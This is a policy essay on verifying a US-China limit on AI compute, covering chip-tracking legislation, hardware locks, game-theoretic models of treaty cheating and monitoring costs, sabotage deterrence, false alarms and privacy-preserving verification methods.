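Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose among signal-delay checks, company attestations and physical inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal background, sensibly objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and a smuggler who knows when the auditor is coming can move chips in time.

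The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible," but Nvidia's engineers may have disagreed. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this," though they never put it in writing.

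On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not yet passed it as of December 4. The version Faisal describes would let the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

The act would create some of the tools and experience that a compute agreement needs, but it would not verify one, because it covers only exported chips. It does not apply to data centers inside the United States, which China would most want to check. It also does not require chips to meter their work or stop working.

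### China's suspicion of back doors

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, but gave no technical evidence that the H20 had any. Nvidia replied the next week that its chips had no "kill switches" and that no government should require them, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports.

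China's worry would be reasonable even if the H20 had no back door. A location check reveals to a foreign server where a Chinese company keeps its computers, and a license that only Washington can renew works as a kill switch. Senator Elizabeth Warren summarized the Chip Security Act as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged," which is close to what the regulator feared. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which also include kill switches.

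If a chip's license needs signatures from both governments, either one can shut down the other's AI industry by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, each government can renew its own licenses, and the lock doesn't limit either of them. Petrie and colleagues describe a possible compromise, in which a chip with an expired license falls back to simple rules, such as a maximum cluster size. A government could then block large training runs by withholding its signature, but hospitals and banks could keep using existing models that run on small clusters.

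### Could two rivals trust one design?

The usual proposal is to publish the design. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each side's experts review every decision in it, remove anything they can't justify, and then take apart a sample of finished devices to confirm that the factory followed the plans. Both sides would also watch the production lines.

Sampling works well against a back door that a manufacturer puts into every chip, if examiners can recognize it, but less well against a state that alters a few of its own chips. Suppose a state disables the meters on 1,000 of its million chips, which is enough chips to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Examiners would have to take apart about 3,000 random chips for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one, even if they never missed an alteration. At the 2025 price of an H100, that would destroy chips worth more than $90 million. An H100 also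 has 80 billion transistors, so examiners would quite likely miss something.

A small, simple device outside the AI chip would be easier to trust, and either country could manufacture it on older production lines. One side could build a large batch to a published design. The other would take home a random sample to dismantle, and both would seal the rest into the data center. British and Norwegian nuclear experts worked on a similar approach for instruments that measure warheads. Servers could also send their traffic through two devices in a row, one from each country. That would partly address China's fear of back doors, because an outside command to an American chip would have to pass through Chinese equipment. But someone might still hide the command in ordinary data.

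In an early version of FlexHEG, a modified network card could serve as the guarantee processor for a whole server. It would track only the data entering and leaving the server, not the computation inside. A monitor could tolerate that gap for a server with eight H100s, which would need about a year to reach 10²³ FLOP on their own. Nvidia's newer racks join 72 chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. If the device were at the edge of such a rack, the chips inside could complete a run of that size in under three weeks without the device detecting it.

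Outside devices are also easier to remove. An owner who expelled the inspectors could reconnect the servers to bypass the devices, perhaps within days, while a good lock inside the chip might take weeks or months to defeat on enough chips. The United States and China could probably agree on outside devices sooner, but these would mainly speed up detection. A longer breakout time would require locks inside the chips, and each government has the most reason to suspect the other's design there.

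## Whether cheating can be answered in time

A limit is stable only if the other parties can discover a violation and respond before it succeeds:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty on long-range nuclear missiles. The assessment separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. All three take time, as does persuading allies.

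Some violations leave almost no time to respond. A large declared cluster can pass 10²⁴ FLOP within a day, so even a prompt alarm would give other governments only hours to act. Only locks on the chips, or limits on how they connect, could prevent such a run. It is harder to judge whether governments could respond in time to violations that take months, such as a country secretly continuing AI development during a mutual pause until it overtakes its rival.

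### Detection without consequences

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what governments would do after they detected a violation. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarizes Iklé's pessimistic answer that detection will not deter a government that expects to discourage, get around or absorb the reaction. Iklé had little faith in world opinion because he thought the public forgets quickly.

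Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a treaty violation. A restorative response puts the injured country back where it would have been without the treaty, while a punitive one goes further and leaves the violator worse off. A restorative response is a weak deterrent because a cheater gains if nobody notices and loses nothing if somebody does. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." Punishment deters better, but the injured country has to spend more on defense and risk an arms race, and it may not want to jeopardize its long-term plans over one violation.

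Even when evidence of a violation is clear, ending the violation can take years. American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, in a place where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one, and Moscow agreed to dismantle it only in 1989. The radar is one of four cases in NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a think-tank study of how states have responded to violations. The radar was still unfinished, so the delay did little harm, but a secret AI program would allow much less time to respond.

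### Catching a halted leader

Gan models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower then secretly resumes. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is picking up methods the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer. Closing the last of the gap depends on the follower's own research, which is slow.

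In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap starts at *G*. The follower catches up in

ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) ÷ δ months

The ratio δ*G*/*a* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. A follower that had been keeping pace six months behind would take 12 months to catch up if diffusion were about four times as large as its own research, and six months if there were no diffusion.

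The six-month and 12-month figures are both judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the model's parameters to match them. With those parameters, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress in the model, a share nobody has measured directly.

Gan's main result is that the 12-month catch-up time shrinks as the pause continues. The pause stops research on stronger models but not the building of data centers, and Gan assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months. A secret program that starts later therefore has more chips. After a year of honest compliance, the catch-up time has fallen to 8.61 months, and after two years to 5.74, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

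A fixed time limit for detecting violations can therefore become too long. Suppose the parties agree at the start that inspectors must find a violation within a year. If the follower begins cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the limit, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

### How much monitoring deters

Gan then asks whether each government would rather comply or cheat. In the model, survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, and the two countries split it equally unless one gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

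| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

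Now suppose monitors make findings at random, at an average rate of *m* per month while someone is cheating. If *w* is the response window in months, the chance that they miss a violation until it is too late is e^(−*mw*). A cheater whom they find in time ends up in the race, because its rival resumes development. The cheater can therefore expect

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*))

Compliance pays 2.5. Cheating is no better than that if

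e^(−*mw*) ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.68

Taking logarithms gives *mw* ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ. It measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation, and the condition for deterrence is

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*

Halving the response window therefore doubles the monitoring required.

Gan assumes that monitoring also reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months. If resuming takes no time, the response window equals the follower's catch-up time, which falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause.

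| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 monitors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, which pays 1.0, than pay for the monitoring.

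The only consequence for a cheater who is caught here is the same race it would have faced without an agreement. Iklé expected this kind of response to be a weak deterrent. It works in Gan's model if both sides value the pause highly, because the cheater also loses the benefits of the pause.

### A 68 percent chance of success

This standard of deterrence requires very little monitoring. At the start of the pause, monitors would need an average of 31 months to find a violation and would have only a 32 percent chance of doing so within the 12-month window. That is just enough to make cheating unattractive to a government with exactly these payoffs. If the government cheats anyway, because it values winning more than Gan assumes or thinks it can hide the violation better, it has a 68 percent chance of success.

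A defense ministry would want better odds, such as the IAEA's 90 percent standard for high assurance. Meeting that standard over a 12-month window would take 0.19 findings a month and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the pause. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, they would have only a 49 percent chance of detecting a violation in time. Under Gan's cost assumptions, then, an agreement could deter a rival that weighs the consequences of cheating but could not protect against one determined to cheat. Monitoring would have to cost less than a third of what Gan assumes to provide 90 percent assurance.

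Those prices are not based on real inspections. If a rival country allowed random visits on the scale estimated earlier for the United States, inspectors would have a chance well above 32 percent of exposing a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, though they could still miss smaller runs.

### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month when both would still cooperate |
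|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Resuming development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 percent of the follower's progress | 2.5 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and gets nothing by diffusion | Never |
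| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

The 31.8-month figure is partly an artifact of the length of Gan's pause. The pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 too little time would remain for a cheater to catch up before it ends.

Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third. Reducing the 10 percent risk used in the payoffs by the same proportion raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting, both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, and the shortest workable window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months.

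Similarity between the rivals makes cheating harder to deter, and this outweighs any of the gains above. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between such rivals could start only if monitoring were much cheaper. At half the assumed cost, 3.45 months would be enough.

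Gan's main example probably makes the follower too weak to represent China. The follower's own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. According to Epoch AI's July figures, Chinese owners held at least 5 percent of the world's AI chips, so their share relative to the United States alone was larger. If 5 percent is closer to the truth, the model's date falls between months 8 and 19.

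Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, and no version in the table reaches three.

### Assumptions behind the model

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so month 18.9 is an example rather than a forecast. The result also depends on how dangerous governments think the race is. The takeoff scenario used in the rest of Gan's model gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3 percent with a three-year pause. At those odds, the leader would rather let a cheater get ahead than resume the race, so its threat to resume is not believable for the first six months. Safety research then makes a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, but cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where racing carries a 28 percent risk, the pause has so little benefit that cooperation ends almost immediately. An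 agreement that relies on the threat of resuming therefore works best if governments think the race is dangerous enough to avoid but not too dangerous to restart.

The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, but actual evidence is often disputed. Roberts recalls the "Yellow Rain" allegations of the 1980s, when the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons but failed to convince many of its own allies. A government can resume its own AI program without convincing anyone, but it needs other countries to make sanctions effective. The months it spends persuading them reduce the time left to respond.

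Gan derives the response window for cheating by the follower but assumes a 12-month window for cheating by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is enough to be decisive, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4. China may worry more about cheating by the leader.

The most doubtful assumption is that being overtaken is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response for three years overtakes the halted leader. But the leader then resumes on schedule and is the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to carry out a cyberattack.

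*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes the opposite, that the first country with artificial general intelligence (AGI) dominates its rival completely. In a nuclear standoff, each side can wait because it could still retaliate with the weapons that survived an attack. In the paper's model, the loser of the AGI race cannot retaliate, so waiting is not safe. Complete dominance is a strong assumption, since the loser would still have its nuclear weapons, at least at first. It also does not justify Gan's criterion, because if the first to arrive wins, a follower that cheats still loses. The assumption matters more when the rivals are nearly equal or the leader cheats.

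Governments could also try to make a rival's lead less decisive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose greater resilience, inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In Gan's model, resilience could help a great deal. If it reduced the value of an unanswered breakout from 3.2 to 2.8, the shortest workable window would fall from 6.89 months to about 3.3.

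### If chip stocks are frozen too

The response window shrinks in Gan's model because compute grows. If both countries stopped adding computing capacity when the pause began, Gan's equations would give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months. An agreement that was workable at the start would then remain workable, as long as nothing else changed.

The freeze would have to apply to total computing speed, measured in H100-equivalents, because a country could otherwise replace old chips with faster ones. It would also have to cover undeclared chips and the factories that could supply more.

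Slower compute growth would help too. Plan A would let compute double once a year. At that rate, if a 12-month lead is decisive, Gan's formula for equal rivals gives about 22 months of cooperation instead of 12.4.

Better training methods could undo much of the benefit of freezing chips. Gan's compute quadruples every year. If training methods kept improving by a factor of three a year, a frozen stock of chips would do the work of a rapidly growing one, and a secret program could use those improvements as soon as it started. A freeze on chips therefore stops the window from shrinking only if the parties also slow algorithmic research. A freeze also doesn't lengthen a window that was too short to begin with. If a six-month lead is decisive between equals, the window would stay at six months, which is less than 6.89 months.

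### Resuming development and imposing sanctions

Resuming development is the easiest response because a government needs nobody's permission, and it can shorten the delay by keeping its staff and data centers ready. But resuming addresses only the fear of falling behind. If the violator is close to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a second country racing toward the same capability adds to the danger.

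Sanctions could add the punishment that a resumed race lacks. Suppose they imposed a further loss of 0.5 in Gan's units on a cheater, half of what the race is worth to it. The shortest workable window would then fall to about 5.4 months, and cooperation would last until around month 26. Daley suggests graduated penalties that begin with enhanced inspection and could include suspending the violator's access to the other party's market.

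The record of sanctions is mixed. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions helped produce the deal that froze its plutonium program, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. Roberts observes that countries tend to help enforce a treaty only when the violation threatens them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq. Sanctions against the United States or China would also hurt the countries that imposed them, and they would have to work within months.

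Governments could commit themselves to a penalty in advance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a speculative mechanism that would automatically degrade some of a country's own assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, if there were credible evidence that the country had broken its commitments. The penalty would then not depend on a rival being willing to act. A country could try to avoid the penalty by building new AI systems without the mechanism, so evidence of that would also have to trigger it. The parties would still need to agree on who judges the evidence, and a mistake could do serious damage.

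### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that might upset the balance of power. States could begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers, and finally threaten assets unrelated to AI. The proposal also calls for building data centers far from cities. Its name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), recalls mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM would disable a project before it succeeded.

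Governments have sabotaged weapons programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear program and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. But David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can also restore a saved copy of a model after an attack, and their chips are spread over many sites. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both of the countries being simulated but never stopped them.

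Delay can still be useful, because an attack that sets a secret program back three months gives the other side three more months to respond. Even a strike after the training run ends could help. The violator would keep its new model, but it would need large numbers of chips to use the model for further research.

Abecassis's main objection is that foreign governments could not see when a rival crossed a red line, such as Hendrycks's example of a project in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. From outside, such a project looks much like ordinary software work by AI, and a country could approach the line in small steps. Recursive self-improvement might also be over before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put the time from the start of that process to superintelligence at months to years.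 They add that red lines need not be precise. Nobody has taken down the United States' power grid, even though the country has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response.

Abecassis recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. A compute agreement does roughly that and gives both sides a way to check compliance. Sabotage therefore seems more useful for enforcing a compute limit than for replacing one.

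The same is true of an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a country that stops its own program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. This repeats Iklé's point about restorative responses. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage still forces a racing country to spend money on protection and makes the riskiest methods less attractive. The objection is also weaker under an agreement, because a country that complies keeps its data centers and existing models, and its rival stops too.

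The threat of attack is weakest against hidden sites, because a cluster must be found before it can be attacked. The threat is more believable against large declared sites, but their owner may have nuclear weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that better defenses could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

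### False alarms

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is close to superintelligence, and start sabotaging its projects. In fact, China was only preparing a national cloud service. Missing a real project could be just as harmful, so a frightened government has reason to act on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and has reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say the race for superintelligence creates it with or without MAIM.

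Even good monitoring produces many false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations in a given year and would wrongly accuse an honest country 5 percent of the time. If there is a one-in-20 chance that the rival is cheating, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 49 percent

If the chance of cheating is one in five before an alarm, it rises to 82 percent after one. Two governments could therefore draw different conclusions from the same alarm because one trusted the accused country less to begin with.

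Gan's model omits false alarms, but a rough calculation suggests they matter. A 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year adds up to about 14 percent over a three-year pause. If every false alarm restarted the race, the expected gain from cooperating would fall from 1.5 to about 1.3, and each country would spend less on monitoring. The shortest workable window would rise to about eight months even if cheating became no more tempting, and cooperation would end around month 14 instead of month 19.

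The obvious precaution is to begin with responses that a government can reverse. It could demand immediate access to a suspicious site, then insist that the owner switch off the chips there, while preparing to resume its own program. Actually restarting that program would be harder to reverse, because the accused country would probably restart its own. A missile strike would be even harder to reverse. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, and Roberts notes that it apparently never persuaded critics that the plant had been making such weapons.

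However, caution delays the response. In Gan's model, if the access dispute and the inspection take two months, cooperation ends in month 10.9, as it would after any other delay of that length. Daley proposes that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and include a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity. An honest government could then clear itself within days by opening the building. It has no established way to clear itself when its rival relies on spies alone.

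## Whether states would accept the limit

A government that opens its data centers to prove its compliance also shows a rival how they work. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this conflict explains why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarizes their argument, each state needs to see enough to judge whether its adversary is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. In simplified form, an agreement is possible only if

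access needed to confirm compliance ≤ access the inspected state can safely allow

The left side is small for missiles in silos because satellites can count them. The condition is hardest to meet when inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work happen together. Gan's limit on what countries will pay for monitoring is a numerical version of the right side.

### What inspectors would learn in a data center

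The same cluster may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. The table, which builds on Daley's examples, lists what inspectors might ask for and what else they could learn from each item.

| Information | Purpose | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Checking the register | Targets for sabotage or missiles |
| Connections between chips | Ruling out large training runs | How quickly the country could mobilize its computing power |
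| Utilization over time | Accounting for chip-hours | Which sites do national security work, and how often equipment fails |
| Network traffic | Finding undeclared work | Customers' data |
| Training code and records | Recomputing samples | The developer's best methods |

Reports that look harmless individually can reveal more together. A rival could use a series of monthly totals to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. It might also combine the totals with satellite images, job advertisements and publications to work out when the laboratory's next model is due. The rival can also store the reports and analyze them later with better AI, so a cautious government has to consider what future systems could extract from them.

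Checking how chips are used tends to be more intrusive than checking where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates using signal delay to check a chip's location as not invasive, but auditing the computing power cloud companies supply to customers as relatively invasive. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may block verification before technical limits do.

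### How doubt leads to more demands

Daley argues that secrecy and doubt reinforce each other in a loop:

1. A government fears that inspectors will learn too much, so it restricts what they may see.
2. With less information, the other government is less sure that its rival is complying.
3. Politicians, security officials and agencies whose consent the agreement needs point to this doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
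4. Meeting the higher standard takes more access, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage.

Progress in AI speeds up the loop. Better analysis helps inspectors detect a forbidden training run from limited data, but it also helps them extract secrets from the same data. Better training methods give opponents of the limit a new reason to say that it no longer works. Daley concludes that a stronger monitoring system can make an agreement harder to reach.

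Nobody has tried to negotiate a compute cap, so the loop is a prediction from the history of arms control. Inspections succeeded at the Votkinsk missile factory, but inspectors there could do much of their job from the gate, while compute inspectors would need to know much more about what happens inside the facilities they monitor.

### Who decides what is adequate

The third step depends on how much proof a government demands. In Nancy Gallagher's account of nuclear verification, whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgment, as it was in the 1963 test ban talks. Engineers can measure the smallest violation their instruments can detect, what evasion costs and how often false alarms occur. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

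Supporters and opponents of an agreement could likewise accept that the power meter caught 87 percent of the best-disguised training runs in simulations, yet disagree about the risk. A supporter could say that few governments would cheat at those odds, while an opponent could say that missing about one run in eight might be enough to lose the race.

The parties to a compute cap would have to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, how soon, and with what probability. Daley expects some opponents to try to block the agreement by making demands that they present as engineering requirements, although other objections will expose real flaws.

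To tell the two apart, Daley proposes testing the verification system against an agreed description of the violator. Independent teams would repeat the tests, disclose their funders and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel that both governments trusted would handle the sensitive parts, so that no one could use the results to learn how to cheat. This could stop the parties from reopening every technical question whenever they neared a deal, but only if they did trust the panel.

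### Proving compliance and nothing else

Inspectors would learn fewer secrets if they were told only whether a site had complied with the agreement. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make this possible. Suppose a site reports its utilization every hour to the nearest percent. Each report has 101 possible values and carries up to log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits of information, which adds up to about 4,800 bits in a 30-day month. A monthly yes-or-no answer on whether every training run stayed below the cap carries at most one bit.

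Daley uses the term filterability for the requirement that the inspected party be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, without relying on their promise to ignore everything else.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because they must confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a method that compares the object with a warhead already known to be genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it at random from deployed weapons. A mask of unknown composition scrambles both measurements, so inspectors can see whether the two match but cannot work out the design from either one. The method doesn't transfer directly to AI because training runs, unlike warheads of one type, are not nearly identical.

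A closer equivalent for AI is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Under a compute cap, a developer would ideally prove that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The developer could in principle prove every training step, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Yonadav Shavit's judgment that such proofs are too inefficient for large runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) therefore suggests starting with forms of fine-tuning that change only a small component added to the model.

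Proving the result of training takes less computation than proving the process. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a model and proves that it achieves a claimed score on certain texts, without revealing its parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* points out that the computation needed for this kind of proof does not depend on the number of training steps. This helps with ordinary audits, but enforcing a compute cap requires knowing how much training took place. The auditor in *zkLLMPoT* also learns the model's declared architecture, which a developer may want to hide.

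Even a perfect proof about a declared model would not rule out a second, undeclared one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to address this with devices, controlled by the inspectors, that record a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center. If inspectors later asked about some of that traffic, the operator would have to show that declared work had produced it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, combines similar recording devices with recomputation and strict control over what leaves the auditing environment. The system would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.

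Researchers have made the most progress on a different task, testing a secret model on secret questions. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that such mutually confidential tests had covered only a small language model. By November, *Double Blind Evals* (2026) had described a live test of a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The team ran the model in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps its contents hidden from the other people involved. The questions came from a private set owned by MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. A second test, with Singapore's AI safety institute, used private questions about content harmful in Singapore.

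This is real progress, but far from verifying a compute cap. The tests measured how a small 2025 model behaved, not how much compute was used to train it. The enclave also ran on Google's own cloud, which China is unlikely to accept for its secrets. Daley says other recent work has measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but has not tested a whole system against a hostile state.

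For training, a data center that both sides trust looks more practical for now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one could be ready in one to six years. A low-technology version might be ready sooner if governments were willing to limit the information that leaves the building and the staff's contact with outsiders. None of these methods would stop intelligence agencies from combining what the inspectors report with what they learn elsewhere.

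### What the leader and the follower would give up

Better monitoring cannot help if one side prefers the race. A state gains little from restraining itself alone, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, it would weaken its own AI industry and still face the dangers of other countries' systems. Both sides therefore have to want a mutual limit, and how attractive it is to each depends on its form:

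| Form of agreement | Effect on the leader | Effect on the follower |
|---|---|---|
| The same cap on every training run | Can no longer use its extra chips for larger runs | Can catch up to the cap |
| A freeze on each country's chips | Keeps its lead in chips | Stays behind |
| Equal limits on total chips | Must give up chips or wait | Gains equality |
| Advance warning of large runs | Gives up surprise | Learns what the leader is doing |

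The United States is ahead in both models and chips, so the freeze would suit it better than the other three. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, estimates that if Washington takes a transactional approach to chip sales, American computing capacity will peak in 2027 at seven times what Chinese companies can use. A freeze at that point would leave China with about 14 percent of the American total, well below the 60 percent naval ratio that Japan eventually rejected.

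Chinese commentators already suspect this purpose. Qi's article in the state newspaper Global Times, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), reported that Chinese experts saw American calls for a slowdown and American opposition to one as two ways of containing China. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a Townhall column, recounts that when the columnist praised Soviet-American nuclear coordination to someone in Beijing, the person replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

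American officials worry about losing the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. According to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That objection would be weaker if China agreed to pause, although Bessent has also said it is important to stay ahead.

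How much the leading state would give up by accepting the limit depends on how valuable its lead is. If a lead could become permanent, even the advance warning in Daley's agreement would appeal only to the state that is behind.

The American and Chinese governments might give up some national advantage if they feared losing control of AI. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that China's Communist Party may be most afraid that an American company will rush out a model nobody can control, because the resulting chaos could threaten the party's rule. President Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control. This is some evidence of shared concern, but Xi has also made clear that China aims to lead in AI.

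### Pressure as a way to a deal

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. On this view, trade restrictions are a bargaining tool, because China has more reason to sign an agreement if it expects to fall further behind without one.

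Rhodium Group estimates that strict controls on chip sales, smuggling and remote access would double the American advantage in 2027, from six times China's compute to twelve. By 2030 the advantage would be 17 times if Chinese factories expanded slowly, but only five times if they expanded well. The threat of such controls is therefore likely to be strongest in the next few years.

Some object that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient faster. Rhodium Group associates this argument with Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, and others who want China to keep depending on American chips. But China is already trying to end that dependence. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) said that China did not want the chips it could buy, and Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed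 few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could license. Selling China more chips may therefore give the United States less influence than Huang hoped, and offering to sell them may be a weak incentive for China to sign a deal.

China can also retaliate. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals needed to make many high-technology products. Rhodium Group expects concern about retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to either strict controls or open trade. If Beijing shares that expectation, it has less reason to give in.

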